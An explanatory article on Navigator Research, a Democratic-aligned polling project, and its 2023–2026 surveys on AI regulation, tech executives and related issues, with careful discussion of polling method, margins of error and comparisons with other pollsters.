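# Navigator Research polling on AI regulation and Big Tech, 2023 to 2025

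## What Navigator Research is and how its polls work

Navigator Research is an American polling project, aligned with the Democratic Party, that surveys registered voters and advises progressive groups and officials on how to talk about current issues. It began in 2018 with questions about the economy, corruption and Donald Trump. By early 2025 it was asking about technology executives in government, and that December it published *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a report devoted to artificial intelligence and the data centers used to train and run it.

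Navigator Research is open about wanting one side to win the arguments it tests. This preference shapes which questions it asks, but doesn't make its results wrong. How much readers can conclude from a shift of three or four points depends on the details of its polling method.

### Who runs it and who pays

For its first report, Navigator Research surveyed 1,009 registered voters on April 3–5, 2018, and drew on an online discussion among 25 voters without strong party ties. The Hill's *New Dem polling effort aims to sharpen message for midterms* described the launch as an effort by Democratic strategists to improve their party's case before that year's congressional elections. Jefrey Pollock, president of the polling firm Global Strategy Group, thought Republicans had long paid closer attention to language. "We're trying to do a progressive version of that," he said, in a remark reprinted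 in The Democratic Strategist (2018).

Two Democratic firms, Global Strategy Group and GBAO, lead the national polling. Navigator Research's *Our Mission* names Nick Gourevitch of Global Strategy Group, Margie Omero of GBAO and Molly Murphy of Impact Research as its pollsters. They also work for candidates. According to Global Strategy Group's page *Nick Gourevitch*, he polled for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and has worked for the Democratic Party's main committees for House and state legislative races. Global Strategy Group also has corporate clients. Its page *Tim Campbell*, about a member of its Navigator team, lists Google among them. This is relevant to polls about technology companies, but it isn't evidence that a client influenced a question.

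An advisory committee gives strategic direction. In December 2025 Russell and colleagues listed eleven members, including Mike Podhorzer of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation; Navin Nayak of the Center for American Progress Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank; and Christina Reynolds of EMILY's List, which works to elect Democratic women who support abortion rights. Others came from Planned Parenthood Action Fund, Working Families, the Roosevelt Institute and EquisLabs. The list changes, and Navigator Research's *Influence of Tech CEOs* (2025), from that March, has only seven names. Unions, which have a stake in what the public thinks about machines replacing workers, have been represented on the committee since the launch.

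Navigator usually describes its purpose as informing "allies, elected leaders, and the press". Its earlier statements were blunter. In *A Guide for Advocates* (2018), Navigator Research promised the language needed to "make and win key policy arguments", and on an older page about the project it offered "winning progressive messages". The current mission page omits the word "progressive", but Navigator still offers guidance for advocates.

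It is harder to establish who funds Navigator. It is a campaign "incubated within The Hub Project", a progressive communications group that started in 2016, according to the group's job notice *Senior Manager, Polling & Analytics*. The notice describes the Hub as a project of New Venture Fund, a tax-exempt charity. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, instead places Navigator under the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit with more legal freedom to engage in politics. Both may be right, since Capital Research Center's *Foundation Watch* describes the Hub as having two arms, one under each fund.

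Neither fund is necessarily the original source of the money. The Sixteen Thirty Fund lends projects its legal and tax status, and in a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Sixteen Thirty Fund* it describes itself as "not the original source of funding" for them. The Hub does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Hub Project*, which links the group to a 2015 plan that consultants wrote for the Wyss Foundation, a large liberal philanthropy. The names of the donors behind any particular Navigator poll, and the amounts they gave, are not public.

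### The national survey and the battleground surveys

Navigator runs its national survey about every three weeks. In a typical edition, from December 2025, Global Strategy Group interviewed 1,000 registered voters online over five days. It recruited them from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a vendor to take surveys, and checked them against a voter file, a database of registered voters built from public records. It also took care that the sample matched the country's registered voters on a range of demographic traits.

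It then interviewed 100 more Hispanic voters, 102 more African American voters, 78 more Asian American and Pacific Islander voters and 102 more independents. It added these interviews because a sample of 1,000 contains too few people from some of these groups to say much about them. In the national figure, each group should count only in proportion to its share of the electorate. Navigator's reports usually call the respondents "Americans", but the survey excludes adults who are not registered to vote.

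Navigator's battleground surveys are separate from its national polls. For Navigator Research's *Views of Project 2025 in the Battleground* (2024), Impact Research texted voters a link to an online questionnaire and collected answers from 1,500 likely voters in 61 closely contested congressional districts, 30 held by Democrats and 31 by Republicans. (Project 2025 was a conservative plan for a second Trump presidency.) Navigator Research's *Perceptions of Utility Costs in the Congressional Battleground* (2026) used the same approach in 62 districts. Because the battleground and national polls use different firms, populations and contact methods, a difference between their results is almost no evidence that opinion has changed.

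### What the margin of error covers

Navigator gives its national surveys a margin of error of plus or minus 3.1 points. The figure comes from a textbook formula. If a pollster draws *n* people at random from a population in which a share *p* holds some view, the share in the sample will vary from draw to draw with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That is largest when opinion divides evenly, at *p* = 0.5, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. For 1,000 interviews:

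$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031$$

The same formula gives the 2.5 points that Navigator reports for its 1,500 battleground interviews.

A comparison of two polls carries the error of both. Independent errors add as squares, so the margin on a change between two surveys of 1,000 is

$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 3.1^2} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

If support for a policy goes from 60% to 63%, a real rise may still be the most likely explanation, but chance could easily produce the same change.

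Navigator often reports a net figure, the positive share minus the negative share. Nets vary even more between polls than single percentages do, because a respondent who switches from favorable to unfavorable lowers one share and raises the other. For an item at 49% favorable and 41% unfavorable, a net of +8, the margin of error is about 5.9 points on the net and about 8.3 points on a change in that net between two polls.

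The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. With 200 respondents, it is 6.9 points on a single percentage and nearly 10 points on a change between two such groups. This matters most for independents, who are usually the smallest of the three party groups in a poll and the one whose views strategists most want to know. The extra hundred interviews help, but a swing of six or seven points among independents is still weak evidence that opinion has changed.

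This arithmetic assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel doesn't have. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel by drawing residential addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult some chance of selection. Nobody can calculate that chance for someone who signed up with a survey vendor. Matching the sample to the electorate on age or race removes some of the distortion, but neither matching nor a bigger sample can remove a difference the pollster never measured. For example, people who answer questionnaires online may well be more comfortable with new technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a poll about AI.

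Weighting also increases the margin of error, because when some respondents count for more than others, the sample behaves as if it were smaller. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo (2025), in *National Survey of Likely Voters*, also had a final sample of 1,000, which YouGov matched down from 1,165 interviews. They reported a margin of 3.47 points after allowing for weighting, which is what the simple formula would give for about 800 interviews. Navigator's 3.1-point margin is not adjusted for weighting, so it is best read as a minimum. Changes over time are somewhat more reliable than levels, because a panel that leans the same way in two successive surveys will distort both by about the same amount.

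### How Navigator tests messages

Much of Navigator's work involves comparing question wordings. In a split sample, the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. The groups come from the same panel, with the same quirks, and should be alike except for the wording they saw, so a gap larger than sampling error is good evidence that the wording made the difference, at least among people like those on the panel.

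Navigator Research also asks respondents to choose between an argument and a reply to it. In *Cuts and DOGE* (2025), the conservative argument was that the federal government was bloated and that it was time for big cuts. One progressive reply was that there was waste to cut, but that Trump and Republicans were cutting recklessly. Respondents chose this reply over the conservative argument by 56% to 44%. They chose a second reply, which criticized the reckless cuts without acknowledging waste, by 52% to 48%. Navigator advised its readers to acknowledge waste.

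The nets of +12 and +4 make the evidence for that advice look stronger than it is, though the advice may still be right. The replies differ by four percentage points, and if half the sample saw each pairing, the margin of error on that difference is about six points. The gap was wider among independents, 64% to 53%, but they are a much smaller group. The result also depends on how well the pollster, who writes both sides, presents the opposing case. Navigator used the same format for data centers in December 2025.

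Navigator uses a market research technique called MaxDiff to rank the items in long lists. Navigator Research's *How to Frame Project 2025* (2024) used it to test nine hostile descriptions of the plan. Respondents saw the descriptions in sets of three and picked the most and least concerning in each set. The pollsters used these choices to calculate how likely each description was to rank as the most concerning. The top description, which called the plan "unprecedented" and warned of new powers for Trump, scored 18.8%, and the lowest scored 6.5%.

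The MaxDiff scores for the nine statements add up to 100, so the average is about 11. They measure how worrying voters found each statement relative to the others, so a score of 18.8% doesn't mean that 18.8% of voters were worried. The scores could have been the same if every respondent had found all nine statements very worrying, or all nine barely worrying. An advocate can use them to choose among the statements, but not to judge whether any of the statements is effective.

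### A worked example: four names for one office

In February 2025 Navigator asked voters for their opinion of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Trump had set up and that the public associated with the billionaire Elon Musk. It used four names for it. Cousens (2025), in *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative*, reported these results:

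| Wording | Favorable | Unfavorable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) | 40% | 36% | +4 |
| DOGE | 37% | 34% | +3 |
| Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) | 37% | 46% | −9 |
| Elon Musk's DOGE | 35% | 48% | −13 |

Adding Musk's name to "DOGE" lowered the net by 16 points. Navigator's slides mark the two long versions as a split sample, but Cousens does not describe how the pollsters assigned the two short ones. The 16-point gap in nets exceeds the margin of error whether 500 people saw each wording (about 11 points) or only 250 did (about 15), though narrowly in the second case. The long names show nearly the same pattern, which makes the gap more believable.

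Between the short versions, the favorable share fell only from 37% to 35%, while the unfavorable share rose from 34% to 48% and the share with no opinion dropped from 29% to 17%. So naming Musk seems mainly to have led people who otherwise had no opinion to a negative one, and to have turned few supporters against the office. On the long versions, the change was largest among Democrats, whose net favorability fell from −44 to −69. Among independents it rose slightly, from −20 to −14, which is well within sampling error for a group that size.

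Other pollsters' results suggest that the difference between wordings is more reliable than any single favorability figure. YouGov (2025) used the office's full name that month and found 39% favorable and 36% unfavorable, close to Navigator's result. But a Marist poll taken a few days later, which PolitiFact cited, found DOGE at 39% favorable and 44% unfavorable. The office's net favorability when Musk wasn't named thus differed by eight or nine points between pollsters.

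Musk's name changed what people thought of his department, but it didn't make them more worried about the cuts. In the same February survey, Navigator asked half its respondents how concerned they were about the Trump administration's spending cuts and layoffs, and asked the other half about cuts that Musk's department had been given the power to make. The answers were so similar that the pollsters merged them.

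It is hard to infer votes from any of these results. Respondents were rating a government office, not a candidate, and they answered moments after reading the wording, without hearing any opposing argument. Opinion can shift a lot under such conditions, as it did in the Project 2025 survey, where net support for the plan fell from −13 to −48 in a single sitting as respondents read its policies and then nine attacks on it. They were not surveyed again a month later to see how much of that drop had lasted. A wording can also do well against a neutral label and still be a weaker choice for a campaign than another message. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Concerned About Cuts to Critical Programs* (2025), from a survey that April, 29% were more concerned that Musk had too much power and was recklessly cutting programs, while 46% chose a statement about Republican plans that named Social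 Security, Medicaid, the Department of Education and abortion.

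## Jobs, strikes and technology executives, 2023 to early 2025

Navigator was late to poll on AI. In 2023 and 2024 the direct questions about it came from Global Strategy Group, the firm that conducts Navigator's national interviews, which published two AI surveys under its own name rather than Navigator's. The firm wrote them partly for companies that were considering using AI. But the surveys cover the same population as Navigator's polls, registered voters, in samples of about 1,000, so they are the closest thing to a baseline for Navigator's later results.

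### Global Strategy Group's AI surveys

Global Strategy Group interviewed 1,000 voters online on April 13–16, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and published the results that May in *Artificial Intelligence in America* (2023). Twelve percent were following news about AI extremely closely, and another 36% somewhat closely. Among those familiar with ChatGPT, 16% had used it. The firm repeated the news question in March 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence in America* (2024), published in April, and the share following AI news at least somewhat closely had risen only slightly, from 48% to 50%.

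Expectations about jobs changed much more. In both years the firm asked whether advances in AI would lead overall to more jobs for people or fewer:

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 54% | 69% |
| More jobs | 19% | 14% |
| No change | 8% | 6% |
| Don't know | 18% | 11% |

The 15-point rise is more than three times the margin of error for a change between two samples of this size. About half of it corresponds to a fall in the share with no opinion. The rise was concentrated among voters without a college degree. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 51% to 70%, compared with a rise from 62% to 66% among graduates. Graduates were more pessimistic in 2023, but a year later there was no clear difference between the groups.

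In 2023 Global Strategy Group listed twelve possible concerns about AI and asked respondents to pick the two that worried them most. Job loss across industries came first, at 30%, and only 8% picked a threat to their own job. The firm concluded that few voters thought their own job was at risk, although 16% picked the replacement of people in their own industry. The question can't establish that conclusion, because someone who expects to be out of work may still worry more about data privacy or foreign governments.

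General opinion of AI also worsened. The survey results show that the share expecting AI to have a mostly negative impact on society rose nine points, from 28% to 37%. Global Strategy Group's *GSG's new report looks beyond the buzz*, written for a business audience, gave the rise as 11 points, which was the gap between negative and positive answers in 2024.

Navigator Research found broad support for AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, but the figures don't form a trend because it asked different questions. In 2023 it asked about having a federal agency regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Voters supported this by 52% to 27%, and Republicans by 47% to 34%. In 2024 it asked whether there should be more or less government regulation of AI, which is easier to agree on than a particular regulator. Overall, 67% wanted more, including 72% of Democrats, 59% of independents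 and 64% of Republicans.

When Global Strategy Group asked in 2024 who should be in charge, 31% chose a new federal agency, 19% chose self-regulation by the private sector and 16% chose Congress. Republicans were almost evenly split between a new agency (26%) and self-regulation (23%), while Democrats preferred an agency to self-regulation by 37% to 13%.

The same survey asked about ten possible AI laws, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least 55 points on each. Three-quarters of voters backed a law to ensure new jobs for people whose jobs AI threatens. The firm mentioned no costs of these laws or arguments against them, so the results are probably close to the most support the laws could expect in a real debate. Asked about a candidate who favored more AI regulation, 49% said they would be more likely to support that candidate, but 40% said it would make no difference.

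The surveys' business purpose is clearest in the questions and the advice. In 2024, three-quarters of respondents said it was not okay for companies to replace people with AI, and 55% wanted companies to disclose how many jobs they cut because of AI. Global Strategy Group advised companies adopting AI to say that they still relied on people, though a union could have used the same results to demand limits on layoffs.

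### The 2023 strike poll

Navigator came closest to the subject of AI and work in September 2023, when it polled voters on strikes by the United Auto Workers and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. *Most Americans Are Favorable Towards Unions, Including the UAW and WGA* (Cousens, 2023) reports that 78% sided with the auto workers over the car companies and 76% with the writers over the studios. Among Republicans, 69% sided with the auto workers and 67% with the writers.

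AI was one of the main issues in the writers' dispute, but Navigator Research's *Strikes* (2023) has no question about it. Navigator asked respondents, "Which side do you support more?" A respondent could have chosen the writers over pay, or out of dislike for the studios, without having any view on AI. Only 27% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of the Writers Guild, so many of the Republicans who took its side had no particular attachment to the union.

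The Associated Press and the research organization NORC (AP-NORC) did ask about AI, two weeks before Navigator's poll. *Half of the public approve writers and actors striking against Hollywood studios* (2023) drew on their survey of 1,146 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Quartz reported that 48% thought it would be good to prevent studios from replacing writers with AI, and 52% thought it would be bad for studios to use AI to help write films and television. Adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to favor preventing replacement, by 55% to 42%.

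Some 55% of AP-NORC's respondents sided with the writers and actors, about 20 points below Navigator's figure for the writers. The two polls differ in population, recruitment and wording, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But AP-NORC found that many people had no strong opinion on either side, which suggests that some of the support in Navigator's poll was weak.

Navigator also tested one argument about technology and jobs during the auto workers' dispute. Cousens reported that 37% agreed more with a conservative statement that the push for electric vehicles was hurting workers, because the cars need fewer parts and manufacturers were moving work abroad. The other 63%, including 44% of Republicans, preferred a progressive statement that blamed corporate greed and cited a 40% pay raise for chief executives. This is some evidence that voters would rather blame employers than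 a new technology for workers' troubles. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI, since the conservative statement was partly a complaint about energy policy and the progressive one had more striking figures.

An incomplete search of Navigator's 2023 and 2024 toplines, which list its questions and overall results, found no question about AI, though one may exist. Its 2024 technology polling included a question about a proposed TikTok ban, on which voters split 42% to 44% (Cousens, 2024, *Americans Are Divided on Support for Banning TikTok*). As late as February 2025, when Navigator asked voters to choose up to five priorities for the president and Congress, the 21 options included vaccines and censorship but not AI (Navigator Research, 2025, *Trump Awareness*).

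### Technology executives in the Trump administration

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, with Musk leading the effort to cut federal spending, Navigator began asking voters about the political influence of technology executives. In surveys on January 30–February 3 and February 20–24, it asked how much influence the executives had and whether that influence was good or bad.

| Group | "A lot" or "some" influence, early February | Late February | Net good thing, early February | Late February |
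|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 69% | 74% | −13 | −16 |
| Democrats | 79% | 87% | −68 | −71 |
| Independents | 56% | 66% | −20 | −27 |
| Republicans | 61% | 62% | +45 | +44 |

The share seeing "a lot" of influence rose more sharply, from 37% to 47%. But Navigator changed the wording between the surveys. According to a footnote to its slides, respondents to the earlier survey rated the influence they expected the executives to have, while respondents to the later one rated the influence the executives had "right now". Either the new wording or three weeks of news about Musk's cuts could have produced the increase, and the polling data are not enough to separate the two effects.

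There is even less evidence that opinion of this influence worsened. The share calling it bad rose from 50% to 52%, well within sampling error, and Navigator had also dropped an introduction about the inauguration. Navigator nevertheless presented the results as "growing majorities". A safer reading is that about half of voters disapproved in both surveys and fewer than four in ten approved.

All three executives Navigator named were unpopular. *Majority of Americans are Concerned Trump's Government Cuts Will Go Too Far* (Cousens, 2025) put Musk at 39% favorable and 53% unfavorable, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at 30% and 54%, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon at 26% and 46%. Musk's net rating had fallen from −1 in December to −14, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. It was −10 in late February, not a meaningful recovery.

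In the same early February survey, Navigator asked voters what worried them most about the executives' influence. Cousens reported that 41% were most concerned that Trump would look after billionaires instead of the middle class, and 32% that the Republican Party would control what news people get online. From a separate list of criticisms of Trump's first actions, 33% chose the statement that he was in the pockets of billionaire chief executives as most concerning. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, described this choice as agreement with the statement.

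### Distrust of companies, or of Trump and Musk?

These results do not necessarily show that Americans distrust technology companies, because both of the feared consequences are about Trump or his party, and the question about influence named Musk. A Republican who dislikes Meta for the way it moderates posts had no obvious way to express that.

The Republican answers suggest that partisanship explains much of the result. Republicans called the executives' influence a good thing by 64% to 20% in late February. Among Trump's 2024 voters, those who strongly approved of his performance called it good by 83% to 8%, while the rest did so by 44% to 32%. If the question had mainly measured opinion of technology companies, strength of approval for Trump should have mattered much less.

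Republicans gave very different answers when pollsters did not mention Trump. In an April 2023 poll by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, 70% of Republicans favored stricter rules for companies like Facebook and Google (*Voters Support Regulating All Big Tech Companies*). Pew Research Center (2024) found that majorities of Republicans believed major technology companies were biased toward liberals.

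Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* is a good check on whether Republicans changed their minds once technology executives began to court Trump. Pew surveyed 5,086 randomly recruited adults on nearly the same dates as Navigator's early February poll. It found that 73% of Republicans had a favorable view of Musk, who was in Trump's government, but 60% had an unfavorable view of Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

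| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech executives' influence in the Trump administration is bad (Navigator Research, February 2025) | 83% | 20% | 63 |
| Unfavorable to Musk (Pew Research Center, early 2025) | 85% | 24% | 61 |
| Unfavorable to Zuckerberg (Pew Research Center, early 2025) | 76% | 60% | 16 |
| More government regulation of AI (Global Strategy Group, March 2024) | 72% | 64% | 8 |
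| Stricter rules for Big Tech (Data for Progress, April 2023) | 74% | 70% | 4 |

These polls differ in method, and Pew counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, so small differences between the partisan gaps mean little. But Democrats and Republicans differed on Navigator's question almost exactly as much as they did in their opinion of Musk, and far more than they did on the questions about regulation.

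Polls disagree about Zuckerberg. Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed 1,000 registered voters in February and found that investor and liberal donor George Soros was the only billionaire on its list whom a majority of Republicans disliked. The polls may disagree partly because they differ in how many people gave an opinion. Only 6% of Pew's respondents had never heard of Zuckerberg and nearly everyone else rated him, whereas 16% of Navigator's gave neither a favorable nor an unfavorable answer. Voters don't dislike every technology billionaire. Napolitan found that 49% viewed Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates favorably and 38% unfavorably.

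Partisanship doesn't fully explain Navigator's own results, either. In the early February survey, Republicans, independents and voters overall all viewed the executives' influence less favorably than Trump's performance. Republicans approved of Trump's performance by a net 79 points and welcomed the executives' influence by a net 45. Independents disapproved of Trump by a net seven points and of the executives' influence by a net 20. Among all voters, the net ratings were +2 for Trump and −13 for the executives' influence.

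Some of that coolness may be about wealth. Navigator Research's *Taxes* (2025), from the same survey, found that only 30% of Republicans would give billionaires a tax cut and 33% would give one to chief executives. Some of it was about Musk. In late February, one voter in ten liked Trump but didn't like Musk, and this mostly Republican group called the executives' influence bad by a net 25 points. The sample included only about 100 of these voters, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is far below the net +75 among Trump's strong approvers.

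The February 2025 questions cannot isolate views of the companies themselves, but pollsters have since asked more directly. Navigator's July 2026 survey of contested districts found technology companies unpopular across party lines (Boudreau, 2026, *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground*). In a Pew poll, 4% of adults had a great deal of confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's interest, and 29% had a fair amount (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026).

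## Views of AI and its regulation, from December 2025 to October 2026

Navigator's December 2025 survey found that voters had mixed feelings about AI. Most wanted more regulation of it, but few considered it a leading issue. By October 2026, support for regulation had grown and three times as many voters counted AI among their priorities. Opinion of AI fell sharply and then mostly recovered.

### The December 2025 survey

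In December 2025, 49% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI and 41% had an unfavorable one. Opinions differed most by sex and age. Russell and colleagues found that 57% of men and 41% of women had a favorable opinion, as did 63% of men under 55. Net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable) was −2 among women under 55 and −9 among older women. The parties differed less than on most issues, with net favorability at +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents.

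College graduates, white-collar workers and people with household incomes above $100,000 liked AI more than other voters did, and the groups that liked it most also used it most. Among all voters, 49% used tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 15% used them several times a day. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), which revisited the survey the following August, adds that 77% used AI at least sometimes and 54% were comfortable using it.

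Many people who liked AI were also worried about it. Seventy percent of voters were concerned about its growing use, including 58% of independents and 73% of Republicans, the party group that viewed it most favorably. Sixty percent wanted more regulation of AI, including 63% of Democrats, 59% of Republicans, 52% of independents and a majority of those who viewed AI favorably.

AI was still a minor political issue. Navigator asked voters to choose the five most important issues for the president and Congress from a list of 22, and *2025Wrapped* (2025) shows that 7% included AI, compared with 57% for inflation. Few voters thought it was a priority for politicians either, with 7% listing it among the main concerns of Trump and congressional Republicans and 6% among those of congressional Democrats. When asked whom they trusted to handle AI, 25% chose Republicans and 23% chose Democrats, while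 the rest trusted neither or were unsure. Russell and colleagues called this "a large opportunity", which is how it would look to the progressive groups that Navigator advises.

### What had changed by October 2026

The table compares December's answers with those from October 1–5, 2026. The last column gives the margin of error on the change, not adjusted for weighting.

| Answer | December 2025 | October 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error |
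|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net favorability of AI | +8 | +1 | −7 | 8.3 |
| Use AI at least weekly | 49% | 56% | +7 | 4.4 |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% | 66% | +6 | 4.2 |
| AI among top five priorities | 7% | 21% | +14 | 3.0 |
| Trust Democrats more on AI | 23% | 32% | +9 | 3.9 |
| Trust Republicans more on AI | 25% | 23% | −2 | 3.7 |
| Trust neither party, or unsure | 52% | 44% | −8 | 4.4 |

The clearest change is in voters' priorities. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share choosing AI as a priority rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October. Each increase is larger than chance would usually produce. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). The question counts a voter's fifth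 choice the same as the first, so the rise doesn't show how many people would base their vote on AI.

*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 42% viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September. Net favorability had fallen 17 points since December, about twice the margin of error. Among women under 55, it had fallen from −2 to −19, while men under 55 still viewed AI favorably by 58% to 37%.

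A month later, net favorability had recovered by ten points, slightly more than the margin of error. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) described this as growing favorability, although favorability had not grown over the whole period since December. Among Republicans, it fell from +17 to −1, then rose to +15. Among men aged 55 and over, it fell from +10 to −10, then rose to +12.

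The September survey may have caught a brief reaction to bad news, since leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown around that time. Or its sample may have been unusually negative. With only three readings, it's hard to tell which. Navigator noted that the recovery followed a summit between Trump and technology executives and an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", but 59% of voters had heard little or nothing about this.

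Other polls suggest that general opinion of AI depends a lot on when and how the pollster asks. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and the net rating fell from +20 in July 2025 to +1 that December. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, asked instead about people's day-to-day lives and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm, little changed since March.

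AI hadn't become more popular as more people used it. Weekly use was already at 55% in September, when AI's net rating was at its lowest. (Boudreau's summary says a majority used AI daily, but the figure is for weekly use.) Frequent users like AI more, perhaps because people who like it are more likely to use it.

The six-point rise in support for regulation is larger than sampling error, and most of it came from Democrats, whose support rose from 63% in December to 74%. Support rose only from 59% to 61% among Republicans and from 52% to 56% among independents, changes well within the margin of error for groups of that size. The gap between the parties therefore grew from four points to 13, though majorities of both still wanted more regulation.

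The rise may not be part of a longer trend. Navigator's October figures, overall and for each party, are within three points of those in Global Strategy Group's survey of March 2024. The December result may reflect a temporary low, or a difference in wording may have lowered it.

### Which party voters trust

Democrats trailed Republicans on trust by two points in December, a difference that was not statistically significant, and led by nine points in October. The Democratic gain roughly matched the fall in the share who trusted neither party or were unsure, while the Republican figure barely changed.

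The comparison may not be fair, however. Navigator Research reports the October choice as Democrats against "Trump and Republicans", whereas Russell and colleagues mention only Republicans in December. If Navigator added Trump's name to the question, that could account for some of the lead. Voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 52% to 33%. Also, 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

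Other pollsters disagree about whether the Democrats are ahead. Rasmussen Reports, which pays for its own surveys, described their advantage that September as significant in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. But when AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, about four in ten trusted neither party, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two, Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). AP-NORC surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, and its "both equally" option gave people another way to avoid choosing.

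Answers about AI regulation divide more by party when the question names politicians. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better or worse than Trump. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans answered "better". That 65-point gap was the smallest on any of eight issues, but still several times the gap on Navigator's regulation question.

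### Trusted regulators, hopes and worries

In October Navigator asked voters to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and the AI industry came first, at 48%. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% of voters trusted nobody on the list.

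The experts' lead is better evidence of what voters want in a regulator than of which institution they would create. Experts can't make companies comply unless a law gives them that power, and the most obvious way to do that would be to put them in an agency. Support for an agency hasn't clearly grown since 2024, when 31% chose one in a Global Strategy Group poll that asked who should be in charge.

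Polls that offer other lists of regulators get different top choices. Fox News surveyed voters a few days after Navigator in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). That is more than twice Navigator's figure for a new agency, but Navigator's respondents were choosing among several regulators, and the Harvard CAPS/Harris question included the reassuring word "bipartisan."

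Navigator found that 40% of voters were more anxious than hopeful about AI, 27% were more hopeful and 26% felt both equally. Among women, 45% were more anxious and 21% more hopeful, while men were evenly divided. Asked to pick two sources of hope, 50% of voters chose health and science, including earlier diagnoses and new treatments, and 36% chose the economy.

Navigator also asked voters about their worries, again having them choose two. It reports that 44% picked safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% society. The society item covered fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn needed skills.

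The economic item combined job losses with a stock market bubble and a possible crash, so this ranking doesn't show that job losses worry voters less than safety does. Someone afraid of layoffs but indifferent to share prices could only choose or reject the combined item. Views on jobs and the economy can differ widely. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs over ten years and 38% expected one on the economy, though the two results come from different waves of the survey.

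Polls that let people rate each worry separately find widespread concern about work. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos survey saw AI as a threat to American workers. Roughly eight in ten AP-NORC respondents called protecting the workforce highly important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Global Strategy Group's 2024 survey also found pessimism about jobs.

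Navigator's safety item also grouped scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI that threatens humanity, so the 44% could include many people who had never thought about losing control of AI. When Quinnipiac separated the dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

### What "more regulation" leaves open

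A voter who favors more regulation might want safety tests for the most powerful models, limits on chatbots for children, or protection from layoffs. Navigator's question doesn't distinguish between these. In December, its wording also linked regulation to limiting AI's "potential negative impact on society", which gave respondents a reason to favor regulation but none to oppose it.

Support may hold up when pollsters do mention a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor and 9% against. But people who want a slowdown wouldn't see it as much of a drawback, and AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. A question that mentioned higher prices or the loss of a local employer would be a harder test of support.

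The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey that presented arguments for and against proposals under consideration in Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five domestic proposals. These results are better evidence of support for particular laws than responses to Navigator's general question, though survey respondents hear the two sides on more equal terms than voters do in a campaign.

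The general question also doesn't show which government people think should act. In Annenberg's first survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% the states, while a third were unsure. When Fox News offered a list in December, almost equal shares chose Congress and the states. The different answer choices probably explain much of this difference, since "the federal government" includes agencies that people may trust more than Congress, and Fox also offered industry and the president. When voters rated each body separately in a Fox poll the following May, 54% gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A preference for federal leadership is therefore weak evidence that voters want to stop states from passing their own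 laws.

### How the results compare with other polls

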